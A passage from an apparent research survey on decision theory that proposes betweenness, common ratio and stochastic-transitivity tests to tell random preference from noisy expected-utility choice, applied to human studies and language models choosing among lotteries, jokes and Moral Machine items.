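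When errors depend on the utility gap, they can produce the last two patterns at clearly different rates without any real violation of betweenness. An experimenter who thinks of errors as occasional slips will expect roughly equal rates and mistake the imbalance for a violation. Suppose M is three-quarters A and the gap between A and B is still 2. The gap between A and M is then 0.5 and the gap between M and B is 1.5. A noisy chooser picks M over A 38% of the time and over B 82% of the time, so it picks M both times in 0.38 × 0.82, or 31%, of cases and avoids M both times in 0.62 × 0.18, or 11%.

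| Pair of answers | Independent noise | Random expected utility, new draw for each question | Random expected utility, one draw for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| M over A, M over B | 31% | 10% | 0% |
| A over M, B over M | 11% | 10% | 0% |
| A over M, M over B | 51% | 78% | 88% |
| M over A, B over M | 7% | 1% | 12% |

The noisy chooser is almost three times as likely to pick M in both questions as to avoid it in both, even though it values lotteries by expected utility, which satisfies betweenness. For a random-preference chooser that draws a new ordering for each question, the two patterns are equally likely. It picks M over A with probability 12% and M over B with probability 88%, so it picks M in both questions with probability 0.12 × 0.88 and avoids M in both with probability 0.88 × 0.12.

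This bears on a dispute about the human evidence. Camerer and Ho (1994), in *Violations of the Betweenness Axiom and Nonlinearity in Probability*, found widespread violations of betweenness, ruled out intransitive choice as their source, and looked for an explanation in how people weigh probabilities. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Violations of betweenness or random errors?*, replied to this kind of evidence that random errors could explain the violations found in several experiments equally well. That reply is worth taking seriously because errors that become common when two lotteries are alike are enough to produce a lopsided pattern like the 31% and 11% in the table.

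Varying the mixture weight can help distinguish noise from a liking for mixtures. If M is one-quarter A instead of three-quarters, the two gaps swap places, and the noisy chooser picks M both times in 11% of cases and avoids it both times in 31%. With an equal mixture, each pattern occurs in 20% of cases. Under noise around expected utility, the direction of the imbalance therefore depends on which component lottery M is closer to. A liking for mixtures would make M popular whether it was one-quarter or three-quarters A. An experiment that used only mixtures close to the better lottery couldn't tell these explanations apart.

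When a language model answers each question in a fresh conversation, its answers are independent and the patterns add nothing to the pairs test. The share of "M both times" minus the share of "M neither time" then equals P(M over A) + P(M over B) − 1, which in the example is 0.38 + 0.82 − 1, or 20 points. The patterns are mainly useful for interpreting older human studies, or for questions that share a context, where a randomly drawn preference ordering might persist from one question to the next. With a shared context, the last column of the table matters most, because a chooser who kept one expected-utility ordering throughout would never produce either violating pattern.

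### What people do when they can mix

Feldman and Rehbeck (2022), in *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, let people build their own mixture M. They showed 144 undergraduates 79 pairs of lotteries over prizes of $2, $10 and $30. For each pair, participants used a slider to blend the two lotteries, and a pie chart showed the blend. An expected-utility chooser should push the slider to one end unless the two lotteries are exactly equal in value, and so should a chooser who draws a different expected-utility ordering each time. But 136 participants chose a blend at least some of the time, and expected utility could describe only one participant's choices.

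The figure of 136 is weaker evidence against extremeness than it appears, because a single blend in 79 tasks is enough to count a participant as preferring to mix. But when Feldman and Rehbeck pooled participants, they found blending in all 79 tasks, and they conclude that extremeness describes people's choices poorly. The participants' choices were also closer to a consistent preference than either simulated noise or simulated choices that stayed near the slider's starting position at the midpoint.

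It is less clear what this implies about the source of the variation. For two of the pairs, Feldman and Rehbeck also asked each participant to choose three times between the two ends of the slider, and found that people who blended more also switched more. They interpret this as *deliberate randomisation*, an idea they take from a 1985 paper by Mark Machina. A deliberate randomiser has a favourite blend of A and B and, when offered only A or B, varies their answers to reproduce it. But people whose choices are noisy might also blend more and switch more. Feldman and Rehbeck point out that expected utility with additive errors produces the same choice data as a model in which the chooser optimises over probabilities directly. They also call their comparison of the two tasks "far from the final word", since it rests on two pairs.

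Adeney's experiment tries to separate the explanations by having participants mix two lotteries with a slider, then later mix one of the two with the blend they had made. Someone who liked the blend best should put all the weight on it the second time, while someone whose slider position merely reflected how strongly they leaned towards one lottery should lean towards that lottery again. Among cases in the main slider treatment where the participant had made a real blend, 14.8% fitted a preference for mixtures and 75.7% fitted the second pattern, which Adeney calls stochastic choice.

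The 14.8% is lower than the 18.2% that random slider positions would produce, so these data show little sign of a widespread taste for mixtures. The 75.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because random positions in the second part, combined with people's actual positions in the first, would fit the stochastic-choice description 68.5% of the time. That description also covers both random preference and random utility, because it requires only that the participant leaned the same way twice.

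We could learn more from the sizes of the two leanings. Suppose a participant puts 70% of the weight on A when mixing A with B, and the slider position represents a choice probability. Under random expected utility, the participant should again put 70% on A when mixing A with the resulting blend. With independent logistic noise, the weight on A should be about 56%, because the utility gap between A and the blend is three-tenths of the gap between A and B.

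Other evidence points towards a wish to randomise. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen gave people 20 repetitions of each problem in four kinds of task. They found that 52% varied their answers in all four, while 17% never varied in any. Nearly 70% varied in at least one problem of every kind, and one of those kinds contained problems where one option stochastically dominated the other. Random expected utility can't produce variation in those problems without lapses. A steady tendency to vary answers in very different tasks looks like a trait, although a careless participant would be careless in all four as well.

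### Mixtures that an ordering can prefer

So far the orderings have obeyed expected utility. If a random-preference model admits others, M can come first. *Rank-dependent* valuations are the best-known example. They apply a distortion to the chance of reaching each payoff level, and then add up the distorted amounts. Take a chooser whose utility is the number of dollars and who replaces each chance by its square root. With payoffs of $0, $40 and $100, this chooser's value is

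$40 × √(chance of at least $40) + $60 × √(chance of at least $100).

Consider a chooser who weights each increment of money by the square root of the chance of receiving it. To this chooser, a 16% chance of $100 is worth 40 × 0.4 + 60 × 0.4, or $40, the same as a certain $40. The equal mixture of the two, M, has a 58% chance of paying at least $40 and an 8% chance of paying $100, so it is worth 40 × 0.76 + 60 × 0.28, or about $47. This chooser takes M over either ingredient every time, without any noise. A chooser who squares the chances instead dislikes mixtures just as consistently.

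Both choosers respect stochastic dominance, because raising any of the chances raises the value. A random-preference model that admits every dominance-respecting ordering can therefore predict any choice share for M from 0 to 100%. If a language model often picks M, that is evidence against random expected utility but not against random-preference models in general.

Passing all three tests does not prove expected utility either, because they test only betweenness, which other theories also satisfy. Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, studies distributions over orderings that obey betweenness but violate expected utility, such as those given by *weighted utility*. A weighted-utility chooser also averages the utilities of the payoffs, but gives some payoffs extra weight. A mixture of two lotteries still has a value between theirs, so a chooser who draws from any distribution over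 these orderings passes the pairs test and never picks M from the menu of three. Lin constructs a distribution over weighted-utility orderings, none of which is an expected-utility ordering, that gives the same choice probabilities as a random expected-utility model on every menu of lotteries with three possible payoffs. Passing all three tests therefore supports random preference over betweenness orderings, a larger class than expected-utility orderings.

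The deliberate randomiser is harder to classify, because its valuation is fixed, unlike a random-preference chooser's, but its variation isn't error. Ryan calls it "purposely noisy", in contrast to the "noisily purposeful" chooser, who has a fixed valuation and makes errors. Majority voting over 15 answers would remove the variation that a deliberate randomiser was trying to produce.

Mixtures can distinguish this chooser from the other two, though, if it can choose a blend directly. Suppose its favourite blend of A and B is 70% A. Between A and B alone, it picks A 70% of the time, as the other two choosers do. Between A and a lottery M that is 70% A and 30% B, it should pick M essentially every time, because M is its favourite blend. Under random expected utility, A would be chosen over M 70% of the time, and under independent noise, 56%.

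Two rougher signs also point to a real preference for M. The first is that M beats A and B each more than half the time, beyond sampling error. Random expected utility rules this out because P(M over A) and P(M over B) add up to 1. Independent noise around any valuation that obeys betweenness rules it out because M's utility lies between the other two. Such a result would therefore rule out both accounts in their usual form. The second sign is that an equal mixture gets more than a third of the choices in the menu of three. Gumbel noise around expected utility caps its share at one third, so a share of 50% would need another explanation.

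### Running the test on a language model

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have offered a language model a choice among two lotteries and their probability mixture. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio to a pair, but it was worse than both of the others, so their experiment did not test betweenness. Nobody has yet run the design proposed below.

The first decision is whether to describe M in one stage or two. A *one-stage* description gives the final chances of 50% for $40, 25% for $100 and 25% for nothing. A *two-stage* description says that a fair coin decides whether you get the certain $40 or the even chance of $100. Under expected utility, the two are the same lottery, but people don't always treat them as the same. Camerer and Ho found that violations of betweenness were less systematic when they presented mixtures in two stages (compound form).

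The one-stage description is better for telling the two accounts apart, because the two-stage version of A against M contains a shortcut. Heads gives A whichever option the model picks, so only tails matters, and tails is A against B. A model that reasons this way will choose A over M as often as it chooses A over B, even if it has a fixed valuation and independent noise. The 88% would then reflect this simplification rather than random preference. The one-stage description allows the same shortcut in principle, but the model has to work it out from the numbers.

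The two-stage version is still worth running as a second condition, particularly on the menu of three, where choosing M means letting a coin decide. A model that leaves hard choices to chance might choose M when the prompt shows the coin, but not when it lists only the final chances. If M's share is much higher in the two-stage version, the model is probably responding to the coin. If M is popular in both versions, it becomes more likely that the model's valuation favours the distribution itself.

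The one-stage lotteries should all list the same number of payoffs, because Birnbaum's work on dominance suggests that this number can change a lottery's appeal. A certain $40 has one listed payoff, but its mixture with B has three. Starting from two risky lotteries avoids this mismatch and the special attraction that certainty has for many choosers. The following set works with any three payoffs.

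| Lottery | Nothing | Middle payoff | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Mixture, three-quarters A | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Mixture, half A | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Mixture, one-quarter A | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The experimenter then changes the middle payoff until the model chooses A over B as often as the test requires. For a chooser with square-root utilities and the same noise as in the earlier examples, a middle payoff of $25 makes A and B equal in value, which suits the menu of three. A middle payoff of $80 leads it to choose A 88% of the time, which suits the pairs test. A real model will need its own pilot to find the two amounts, and the test needs new calls, separate from the pilot's. The prompt should keep the zero in B's row so that every lottery shows three lines.

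The prompt must also prevent the model from taking a "mixture" or "50/50 blend" of A and B to mean putting half the money in each, as a model that has read a lot about investing may do. That is a different lottery, and the misreading would ruin the experiment. Half of the certain $40 plus half of the even chance of $100 pays $70 or $20 with equal probability. The square-root chooser values this at 6.42, more than A (6.32) or B (5), so a cautious expected-utility chooser can sensibly diversify without breaking any axiom. Listing the final chances and avoiding the words "mix" and "blend" should prevent the confusion. In the two-stage version, the prompt can also state that the chooser will receive one of the two lotteries and never part of each.

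On the three-lottery menu, the experimenter should rotate the lotteries through all positions and labels. Otherwise M may often be listed in the middle because it is the natural compromise, and a model that favours the second option will seem to like mixtures. A model that writes out its reasoning may also call M a compromise, so the experimenter should read that reasoning before counting the choice as noise.

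A chooser can favor an option because it is in the middle, as people sometimes do with the medium-priced item on a shelf. One control for this is a second menu of three in which the middle option isn't a mixture of the others. For the $80 set, it could have a 25% chance of nothing, a 45% chance of $80 and a 30% chance of $100, instead of the equal mixture's 30%, 40% and 30%. This lottery dominates the equal mixture, so some expected-utility orderings may put it first, and both accounts allow its share to rise. If the model picks the equal mixture just as often as this improved version, its choices probably depend on the option's position between A and B and only a little on the chances.

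Where the provider returns token probabilities, the experimenter can read M's share from them and plot it against the log-odds of A over B for a range of middle payoffs. Gumbel noise around expected utility predicts a hump. M's share is 33% when A and B are equally likely to be chosen, 31% when A is chosen over B 70% of the time, 24% at 88% and 9% at 99%. Random expected utility with lapses predicts a flat line near zero. A hump of about the right height would be strong evidence for a score attached to each lottery, even if the common-floor rule could also explain the model's pairwise choices.

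## Testing with scaled-down lotteries: the common ratio test

A betweenness test mixes two lotteries with each other, while a common ratio test mixes each of them with a lottery that pays nothing, which multiplies every chance of winning by the same factor, r. For example, if A is the certain $40, B is the even chance of $100, and r is a quarter, then A becomes C, a 25% chance of $40, and B becomes D, a 12.5% chance of $100.

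With the utility of nothing set at zero, every expected utility is also multiplied by r:

v(C) − v(D) = r × (v(A) − v(B)).

The gap shrinks but keeps its sign, so someone who maximizes expected utility and prefers A to B must also prefer C to D, but many people don't. In the best-known version, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, A was 3,000 for certain and B was an 80% chance of 4,000. As Echenique and Tserenjigmid recount, 80% of participants chose A. With r at a quarter, C was a 25% chance of 3,000 and D was a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% chose D. Economists call this switch from A to D the *common ratio effect*, a form of the Allais paradox.

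### Equal shares, shrinking shares and crossings

Random preference over expected-utility orderings leaves the choice probability unchanged, as in the earlier 70/30 example:

P(C over D) = P(A over B).

Independent noise around expected utility doesn't shrink with the gap. If g is the gap between A and B in units of the noise,

P(A over B) = F(g) and P(C over D) = F(r × g).

With a utility gap of 2 and logistic noise, A is chosen over B 88% of the time. At r = 1/4 the gap is 0.5, and C is chosen over D only 62% of the time.

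| r | Log-odds of C over D, independent noise | C over D, independent noise | C over D, random expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A against B) | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 62% | 88% |
| 1/10 | 0.2 | 55% | 88% |

Under logistic noise, the log-odds are proportional to r, so an experimenter who uses several values of r can check whether the log-odds plotted against r lie on a straight line through zero. This is a more demanding test than checking whether the share fell.

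If a model picks A over B as often as it picks C over D, that doesn't prove random preference, because the common-floor rule from the dominance tests predicts the same result. Scaling multiplies both remainders by r, so their ratio doesn't change, and a chooser that follows the rule picks A and C equally often even though it has one fixed valuation.

The random-preference model predicts that choice shares stay the same, and the noise model predicts that they move towards one half without passing it, because r × g has the same sign as g. A *crossing*, where the majority switches options (such as 80% for A and 35% for C), therefore points to a valuation that doesn't follow expected utility.

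Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulate a chooser of this kind, whose utility is the payoff raised to the power 0.8. The chooser also distorts probabilities, treating a 10% chance as 17%, a 20% chance as 26% and a 50% chance as 46%. It values a certain $12 at 7.3 and an even chance of $30 at 6.9, so it prefers A. When r is a fifth, it values C at 1.9 and D at 2.6, so it prefers D, because the distortion inflates the smaller chance more. With the noise in their simulation, the chooser takes A about 60% of the time and C about 31%.

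### The dispute over noise

Experimenters have often tested expected utility by checking whether the same share of people choose A as choose C. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, argue that this comparison is biased. If choices are noisy, the share can fall from 88% for A to 62% for C, which looks like a common ratio effect, even when the underlying valuation obeys expected utility exactly.

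They propose asking for valuations instead. Each participant states a certain sum that they value as much as B, and then a prize that, if offered with probability r, they value as much as D. Under expected utility the two amounts are equal, whereas a real preference for certainty would make the second larger. In an experiment with 900 people, they found no systematic preference of this kind. McGranaghan and colleagues' 2022 online appendix gives the counts for 15 combinations of probabilities. In 12 of them, more people gave a smaller second amount than gave a larger one, and the difference was statistically significant in six. Only one combination showed a significant difference in the direction of the common ratio effect.

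Noise can also distort valuations. Suppose the square-root chooser values the even chance of $100, whose utility is 5, and noise adds or subtracts 0.5. The chooser then states 5.5² or 4.5², which is $30.25 or $20.25, with an average of $25.25. When the chances are cut to a quarter of their original values, the same noise is four times as large relative to the utilities. The stated amounts are then 7² or 3², which is $49 or $9, and the average rises to $29 although preferences have not changed. McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on a *sign test*, which checks whether the second amount exceeds the first in half of cases. In this example it does, provided the two errors are independent.

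Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that the bias in the choice test comes from assuming that noise is independent and identically distributed. They consider random expected utility a better way to add randomness to expected utility theory, and it predicts equal choice shares in the original and scaled-down pairs. They also show that a noisy expected-utility chooser can produce any pair of average valuations, and that the sign test can fail when errors are correlated.

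They propose their own majority test, the *strong paired choice test*, in which A should win at least half the time if and only if C does. Both accounts imply this pattern, as do models in which each pair of lotteries has its own amount of noise. The test therefore can't distinguish between the two accounts, but a failure counts against expected utility under any of these models.

They applied the test to 143 experimental designs with 14,909 observations, which Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann had collected for *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2023). On average, 67% of participants chose A and 48% chose C. The share choosing C was lower than the share choosing A in 79% of the designs. Most participants chose A in the first pair and D in the second in 41% of the designs, and B and then C in 7%.

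In McGranaghan and colleagues' choice experiments, the figures were 10% in each direction. Much of this difference may come from the amounts on offer. One of their designs offered $20 for certain or an 80% chance of $30, and the share choosing the safer option fell from 72% to 39% when both probabilities were multiplied by r = 0.4. When the certain sum was $8, only 19% chose it, so there was no majority for A to reverse. Echenique and Tserenjigmid checked 3,645 combinations of payoffs and probabilities for a chooser who distorts probabilities. Only 383 produced the switch, and in all of them the certain sum was within 20% of the gamble's expected value. A common ratio effect is therefore easy to miss, and because earlier experimenters favoured amounts in this region, the 41% doesn't measure how common the effect is across all possible choices.

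### When a crossing comes from a mixture

Most of the human evidence has only one answer from each person, so there is another possible explanation. In their appendix, McGranaghan and colleagues describe a population in which two thirds prefer A and C and one third prefer B and D. If the first group always chooses A but picks between C and D at random, while the second group makes no errors, A gets 2/3 of the choices and C gets 1/3. The majority then chooses A in the first pair and D in the second, even though everyone's valuation obeys expected utility. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, find the same difficulty when they compare choices with valuations. One person's probabilities of choosing A and C should fall on the same side of one half, but pooling different people can produce a wide range of combinations.

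Asking one person the same question repeatedly avoids the pooling. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, had 115 students make each choice 11 times. They also measured response times, because people usually decide faster when the options differ more in value. If someone chooses an option more often, and the pattern of fast and slow answers also favours it, then under a broad class of noise models the person must value that option more. This method established a preference in almost 90% of cases. In the three common ratio sets, between 9% and 14% of participants truly preferred the risky option when the alternative was certain, compared with 52% to 65% after scaling. At least for these students, noise around expected utility can't explain the whole effect. Before using a language model's response times this way, an experimenter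 would have to show that the model also responds faster when the options differ more in value.

Even a single language model could be a mixture of noisy valuations, like the hybrid model that Chawla and colleagues fitted. Suppose the gap is 2 in favour of A in two thirds of draws and 20 in favour of B in the rest. With r at a quarter, A's share is 59% and C's is 42%, so the majority preference reverses even though each valuation obeys expected utility.

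With logistic noise and r at a quarter, the largest fall that any gap can produce is 27 points, from 94% to 67%. With normal noise, the limit is 29 points. A mixture's fall is the average of its components' falls, so it can't exceed these limits. The 45-point fall in Kahneman and Tversky's data is too large for any mixture of this kind.

Another control compares A with the mixture M from the betweenness test, with A given a weight of 1 − r in M. For example, M is three-quarters A when r is a quarter. This control doesn't depend on the size of the fall. The gap between A and M is r × g, the same as the gap between C and D. Economists call the comparison of these two pairs the *common consequence* test.

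| Chooser | A over B | A over M | C over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random expected utility | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Independent noise around expected utility | 88% | 62% | 62% |
| Mixture of two noisy valuations | 59% | 42% | 42% |
| Simulated chooser who distorts probabilities, r = 1/5 | 60% | 57% | 31% |

The last two columns agree for every chooser whose valuations obey expected utility, whether the variation comes from orderings, noise or both. They also agree under range-scaled noise and the common-floor rule. A clear difference between them is therefore better evidence than a crossing alone that a chooser's valuations violate expected utility. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), a study of how to align AI systems with human preferences, presents human participants with all three kinds of pair.

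### Sorting a language model's choices

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a language model's choice probabilities on both pairs of a common ratio test, so the procedure below is a proposal. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) does evaluate models on the axioms of expected utility, including independence, which the common ratio effect violates.

The experimenter measures how often the model chooses A over B, then how often it chooses C over D at two or more values of r, running each comparison in fresh conversations and in both orders. There are three main outcomes.

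- If the share stays put at every r, the data favour random expected utility. The common-floor rule remains possible, and the menu of three in the betweenness test can help to separate them.
- If the share moves towards one half without passing it, the data favour independent noise, provided the log-odds shrink in proportion to r. At r = 1/4, log-odds of 2 should become about 0.5. If they become 1.5 instead, some other model is needed, perhaps a mixture of the two accounts.
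- If the share crosses one half by more than sampling error, both accounts fail in their expected-utility form. The comparison of A over M with C over D then shows whether a mixture of noisy valuations could be responsible.

A share that moves away from one half, say from 60% to 80%, also fits neither account, even though the majority choice stays the same. The reason for a failure may be hard to find. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, varied the payoffs and probabilities in both tests and found regularities in people's choices that no prominent alternative to expected utility explains.

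The two comparisons need different starting points. A crossing is easiest to detect when A has a modest majority, which calls for pairs whose options the model finds almost equally attractive. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* suggests starting from options with equal expected values. When asked about one gamble at a time, the models it tested took the gamble on 14% to 57% of such trials. These figures pool many gambles, so a model that always gave the same answer to each gamble could also produce them.

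The drop in share, by contrast, is easy to see in a decisive model. If a common ratio pair started at 98.5%, the level of Buchanan and Foster's average trade-off menu, independent noise would predict log-odds of 1.05 at r = 1/4, or 74%. Random expected utility would still predict 98.5%. Testers wouldn't need to look for a less one-sided pair to start with, and a hundred sampled answers would be enough to tell the predictions apart.

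Replacing choices with valuations is less attractive for language models, since their choices and prices often disagree. But the spread of repeated valuations could still help distinguish random expected utility from independent noise. Under random expected utility, each ordering gives the same amount for both pairs, so repeated valuations should be equally spread out before and after scaling. Independent noise predicts a much wider spread after scaling, like the $9 to $49 in the example above. With people, differences between individuals hide most of this effect, but all of a language model's valuations come from one chooser.

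### Avoiding the famous versions

The pair with 3,000 and 4,000 appears in many textbooks, usually with the percentages that chose each option and an explanation of why the pattern is inconsistent. A model that recognizes the pair might reproduce the human majority's choices and produce a crossing, or it might have learned that consistent people choose C after A and produce equal shares. Either result could be mistaken for evidence about the model's preferences.

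*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) examines a related way human biases could enter a model's answers. The experimenters told models how most people had chosen in a series of coin-toss lotteries. Some prompts described people who avoided losses, and others described people who sought gains. The stated number of participants was either 43 or 10,583.

As in the dominance tests, the experimenter can address this by using new amounts. One example is to offer $2,350 for certain against a 72% chance of $3,600, and then a 25% chance of $2,350 against an 18% chance of $3,600. The famous pair is still worth including for comparison, because a model that crosses on it but not on a dozen new pairs with similar starting shares has probably recalled the result. If the model reasons in writing, the experimenter can also search its text for "Allais", "Kahneman" or "certainty effect", though a model may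 recognize a problem without naming it.

The new pairs should also vary in scale and presentation. Blavatskyy and co-authors found the common ratio effect more often when r was low, when the middle payoff was close to the highest one and when people chose between large hypothetical sums. It was less common when experimenters described the lotteries in stages or as frequencies. A language model's payoffs are nearly always hypothetical, so a crossing found with payoffs in the thousands may not appear with small ones. A one-stage description is safer, for the same reason as in the betweenness test.

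## Testing options that are not lotteries: patterns of transitivity

The lottery tests don't apply to options such as jokes, moral dilemmas or city populations, and most data on language models' preferences involve options like these. An experimenter can still test each account using only the choice probabilities for pairs. If a model picks joke x over joke y 80% of the time, and y over joke z 60% of the time, each account sets a minimum on how often the model can pick x over z.

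### Four conditions on three options

Any three options can be labeled so that x is chosen over y, and y over z, at least half the time. Each of the four conditions introduced earlier then sets a minimum for P(x over z).

| Condition | P(x over z) must be at least | Minimum when the other two are 80% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Strong stochastic transitivity | the larger of P(x over y) and P(y over z) | 80% |
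| Moderate stochastic transitivity | the smaller of the two | 60% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | one half | 50% |
| Triangle condition | P(x over y) + P(y over z) − 1 | 40% |

Identical independent noise implies the strong condition. The utility gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either of them, and a larger gap gives a higher choice probability.

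Normal noise with a different variance for each option implies only the moderate condition. This follows from the distance property that He and Natenzon rely on, by which the standard deviation for x and z is at most the sum of those for x and y and for y and z. Suppose x leads y by 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and y leads z by 1 with a standard deviation of 3. The ratios of lead to standard deviation are 1 and 0.33. The ratio for x and z is at least (1 + 1)/(1 + 3), or 0.5, which is more than 0.33. The same holds for any numbers, because adding the numerators and adding the denominators of two fractions always gives a fraction between them. Noise of other shapes need not satisfy the condition, as the earlier cycle among three equally good options showed.

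A chooser with one fixed ordering, who follows it at least half the time on every pair, has to satisfy only the weak condition.

Random preference implies only the triangle condition. If 80% of the drawn orderings put x above y and 60% put y above z, at least 40% do both and therefore put x above z.

Strong transitivity implies moderate transitivity, which implies both weak transitivity and the triangle condition. The triangle condition follows because, if P(x over z) is at least the smaller of P(x over y) and P(y over z), subtracting it from their sum leaves at most the larger one, which can't exceed 1. But weak transitivity and the triangle condition don't imply each other, and pairwise data can distinguish the accounts when one holds and the other fails.

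### Two cases that separate a mixture from a fixed ordering

Suppose x beats y 60% of the time, y beats z 60% of the time, and x beats z only 40% of the time. These majorities form a cycle, so no single ordering agrees with all three, but a mixture of four orderings can reproduce the three percentages exactly.

| Ordering, best first | Weight | x above y | y above z | x above z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
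| x, y, z | 40% | yes | yes | yes |
| z, x, y | 20% | yes | no | no |
| y, z, x | 20% | no | yes | no |
| z, y, x | 20% | no | no | no |
| *Total weight of the "yes" rows* | | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Regenwetter and colleagues give an example of the Condorcet mixture described earlier. A professor choosing where to meet her student picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking on any given day has no cycle.

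Now suppose x always beats y, y always beats z, and x beats z half the time. The weak condition holds, because the ordering x, y, z agrees with at least half the choices on every pair. But no mixture of orderings fits, because every ordering with positive weight would have to put x above y and y above z, and x would then always beat z.

A language model could easily produce this second pattern, odd as it looks, by declining to decide between one particular pair of options and picking at random instead. A constant lapse rate can't produce it because, as shown earlier, constant lapses amount to a mixture of orderings.

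The next table sorts the choice patterns possible with three options. "One ordering, uneven errors" means that the chooser has a single ordering and an error rate that can differ freely from pair to pair.

| P(x over y), P(y over z), P(x over z) | Conditions that fail | Models that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 60%, 85% | none | all of them |
| 80%, 60%, 70% | strong | normal noise with unequal variances; a mixture; one ordering, uneven errors |
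| 80%, 60%, 55% | strong, moderate | a mixture; one ordering, uneven errors |
| 60%, 60%, 40% | strong, moderate, weak | a mixture |
| 100%, 100%, 50% | strong, moderate, triangle | one ordering, uneven errors |
| 90%, 90%, 40% | all four | none |

A failure of strong transitivity alone is the most common finding, and it leaves both accounts standing.

### What people's choices look like

Strong transitivity fails for people even on questions with a right answer. He and Natenzon describe a 1969 experiment in which Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area. The inmates picked it over a rectangle of similar shape 85% of the time, but over one of a very different shape only 67% of the time. Because they split evenly between the two equal rectangles,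 strong transitivity would require the second figure to be at least 85% too. The natural explanation is that areas are harder to compare when shapes differ, which doesn't require anyone's ranking to change.

Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, show a similar pattern. They preferred call B to call A in 63% of trials, A to C in 84%, and B to C in only 69%. Moderate transitivity holds in both experiments.

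The triangle condition has a much better record. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether people's choices between gambles could come from a mixture of orderings. With five options, a mixture can produce a set of choice probabilities if and only if they satisfy 20 triangle inequalities, two for each of the ten sets of three options.

The tests began with Tversky's 1969 data on intransitive choice. Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to cycles, who each compared every pair of five gambles 20 times. Six of them produced choice shares that no mixture of transitive preferences allows, but sampling error could explain the discrepancy for all but one of the six.

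Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated versions of Tversky's gambles and two new sets of five. The updated gambles ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of $28 to an 11-in-24 chance of $22.40, with larger prizes always having smaller chances. Other gambles separated the repeats to stop people from remembering their answers. Birnbaum's objection about independence applies here. Of the 54 combinations of student and gamble set, two showed significant violations, both from the same student, which is fewer than a 5% significance level would produce by chance. In simulations, the test caught violations 77% of the time on average.

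These results are good evidence that people's choices between gambles fit some mixture of orderings, but they don't distinguish random preference from a fixed valuation with noise on the options, because both satisfy the same inequalities.

Regenwetter and colleagues also explain why counting cycles is a poor measure of inconsistency. Reversing one pair in a perfect ranking of the numbers 0 to 101 creates one cycle if the pair is 0 and 2, but 100 cycles if it is 0 and 101. In their experiment, twelve data sets that did not significantly violate the model had more cycles than one of the two that did.

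### Seven open models and 50 options

Chawla and colleagues tested the strong condition on seven open-weight language models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used four sets of 50 items: jokes, US cities to compare by population, isotopes to compare by half-life, and people whom a runaway car might hit, taken from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each set, with four wordings of the prompt and with the two items in both orders. They sampled the answers, and the reasoning models reasoned before answering.

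For every set of three items, Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choice share for the best item over the worst fell short of what strong transitivity requires, and averaged the shortfalls. Sampling error alone produces some shortfall, so they needed a baseline. They scored each item by its average share of wins against the other 49, then fitted a curve that predicted each choice probability from the gap between two scores. The curve could take any rising shape, so the test didn't assume logistic or normal noise. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve. The shortfalls in the real data were significantly larger than those in the simulated data for nearly every model and item set.

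The result held when they analysed each wording and order separately. The typical shortfall beyond sampling error ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. The smallest figures deserve some caution, because a curve over average win shares only approximates the identical-noise model.

This is strong evidence against identical independent noise. But Chawla and colleagues go too far when they write that "no single preference utility, however noisy, can explain the intransitivities", because a fixed valuation can also break strong transitivity if the options have different variances. The result also doesn't count against random utility in the economists' sense, which includes every mixture of orderings.

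Their Moral Machine items are also likely to produce the effect seen with the rectangles. Each item combines a kind of person with a crossing signal, so two items may differ only in whether the same doctor crosses legally. That pair is easier to compare than a doctor and a child in a stroller.

They do give one example that would count against every single ordering. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. If those majorities are real, weak transitivity fails. But 50 items contain 19,600 sets of three, and the published table of controls has no figure for weak transitivity, so it's hard to know how common such cycles are. (A column in that table labelled MST does not stand for moderate stochastic transitivity. It measures departures from the product rule that logistic noise implies.)

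### Whether the mixture model explains the failures

Chawla and colleagues next fitted the hybrid model described earlier, in which each answer comes from one of up to five components, each with its own scores and lapse rate. They summarized each fit by its *effective number* of components, which is 1 if a single component has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads. For human answers to the Moral Machine, the weights were 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of 2.6.

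In the largest human component, the preference is to protect children and pregnant women, and in the next largest it is to protect doctors, executives and people who obey the signal. Gemma 4 31B had a single component, which resembled the largest human one. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st of the 50 cities in its main component and third in two others with a combined weight of 41%. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country, so all three rankings are wrong.

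To check that the extra components weren't just fitting noise, the experimenters held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted the held-out pairs as well as a single set of scores did, or better. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

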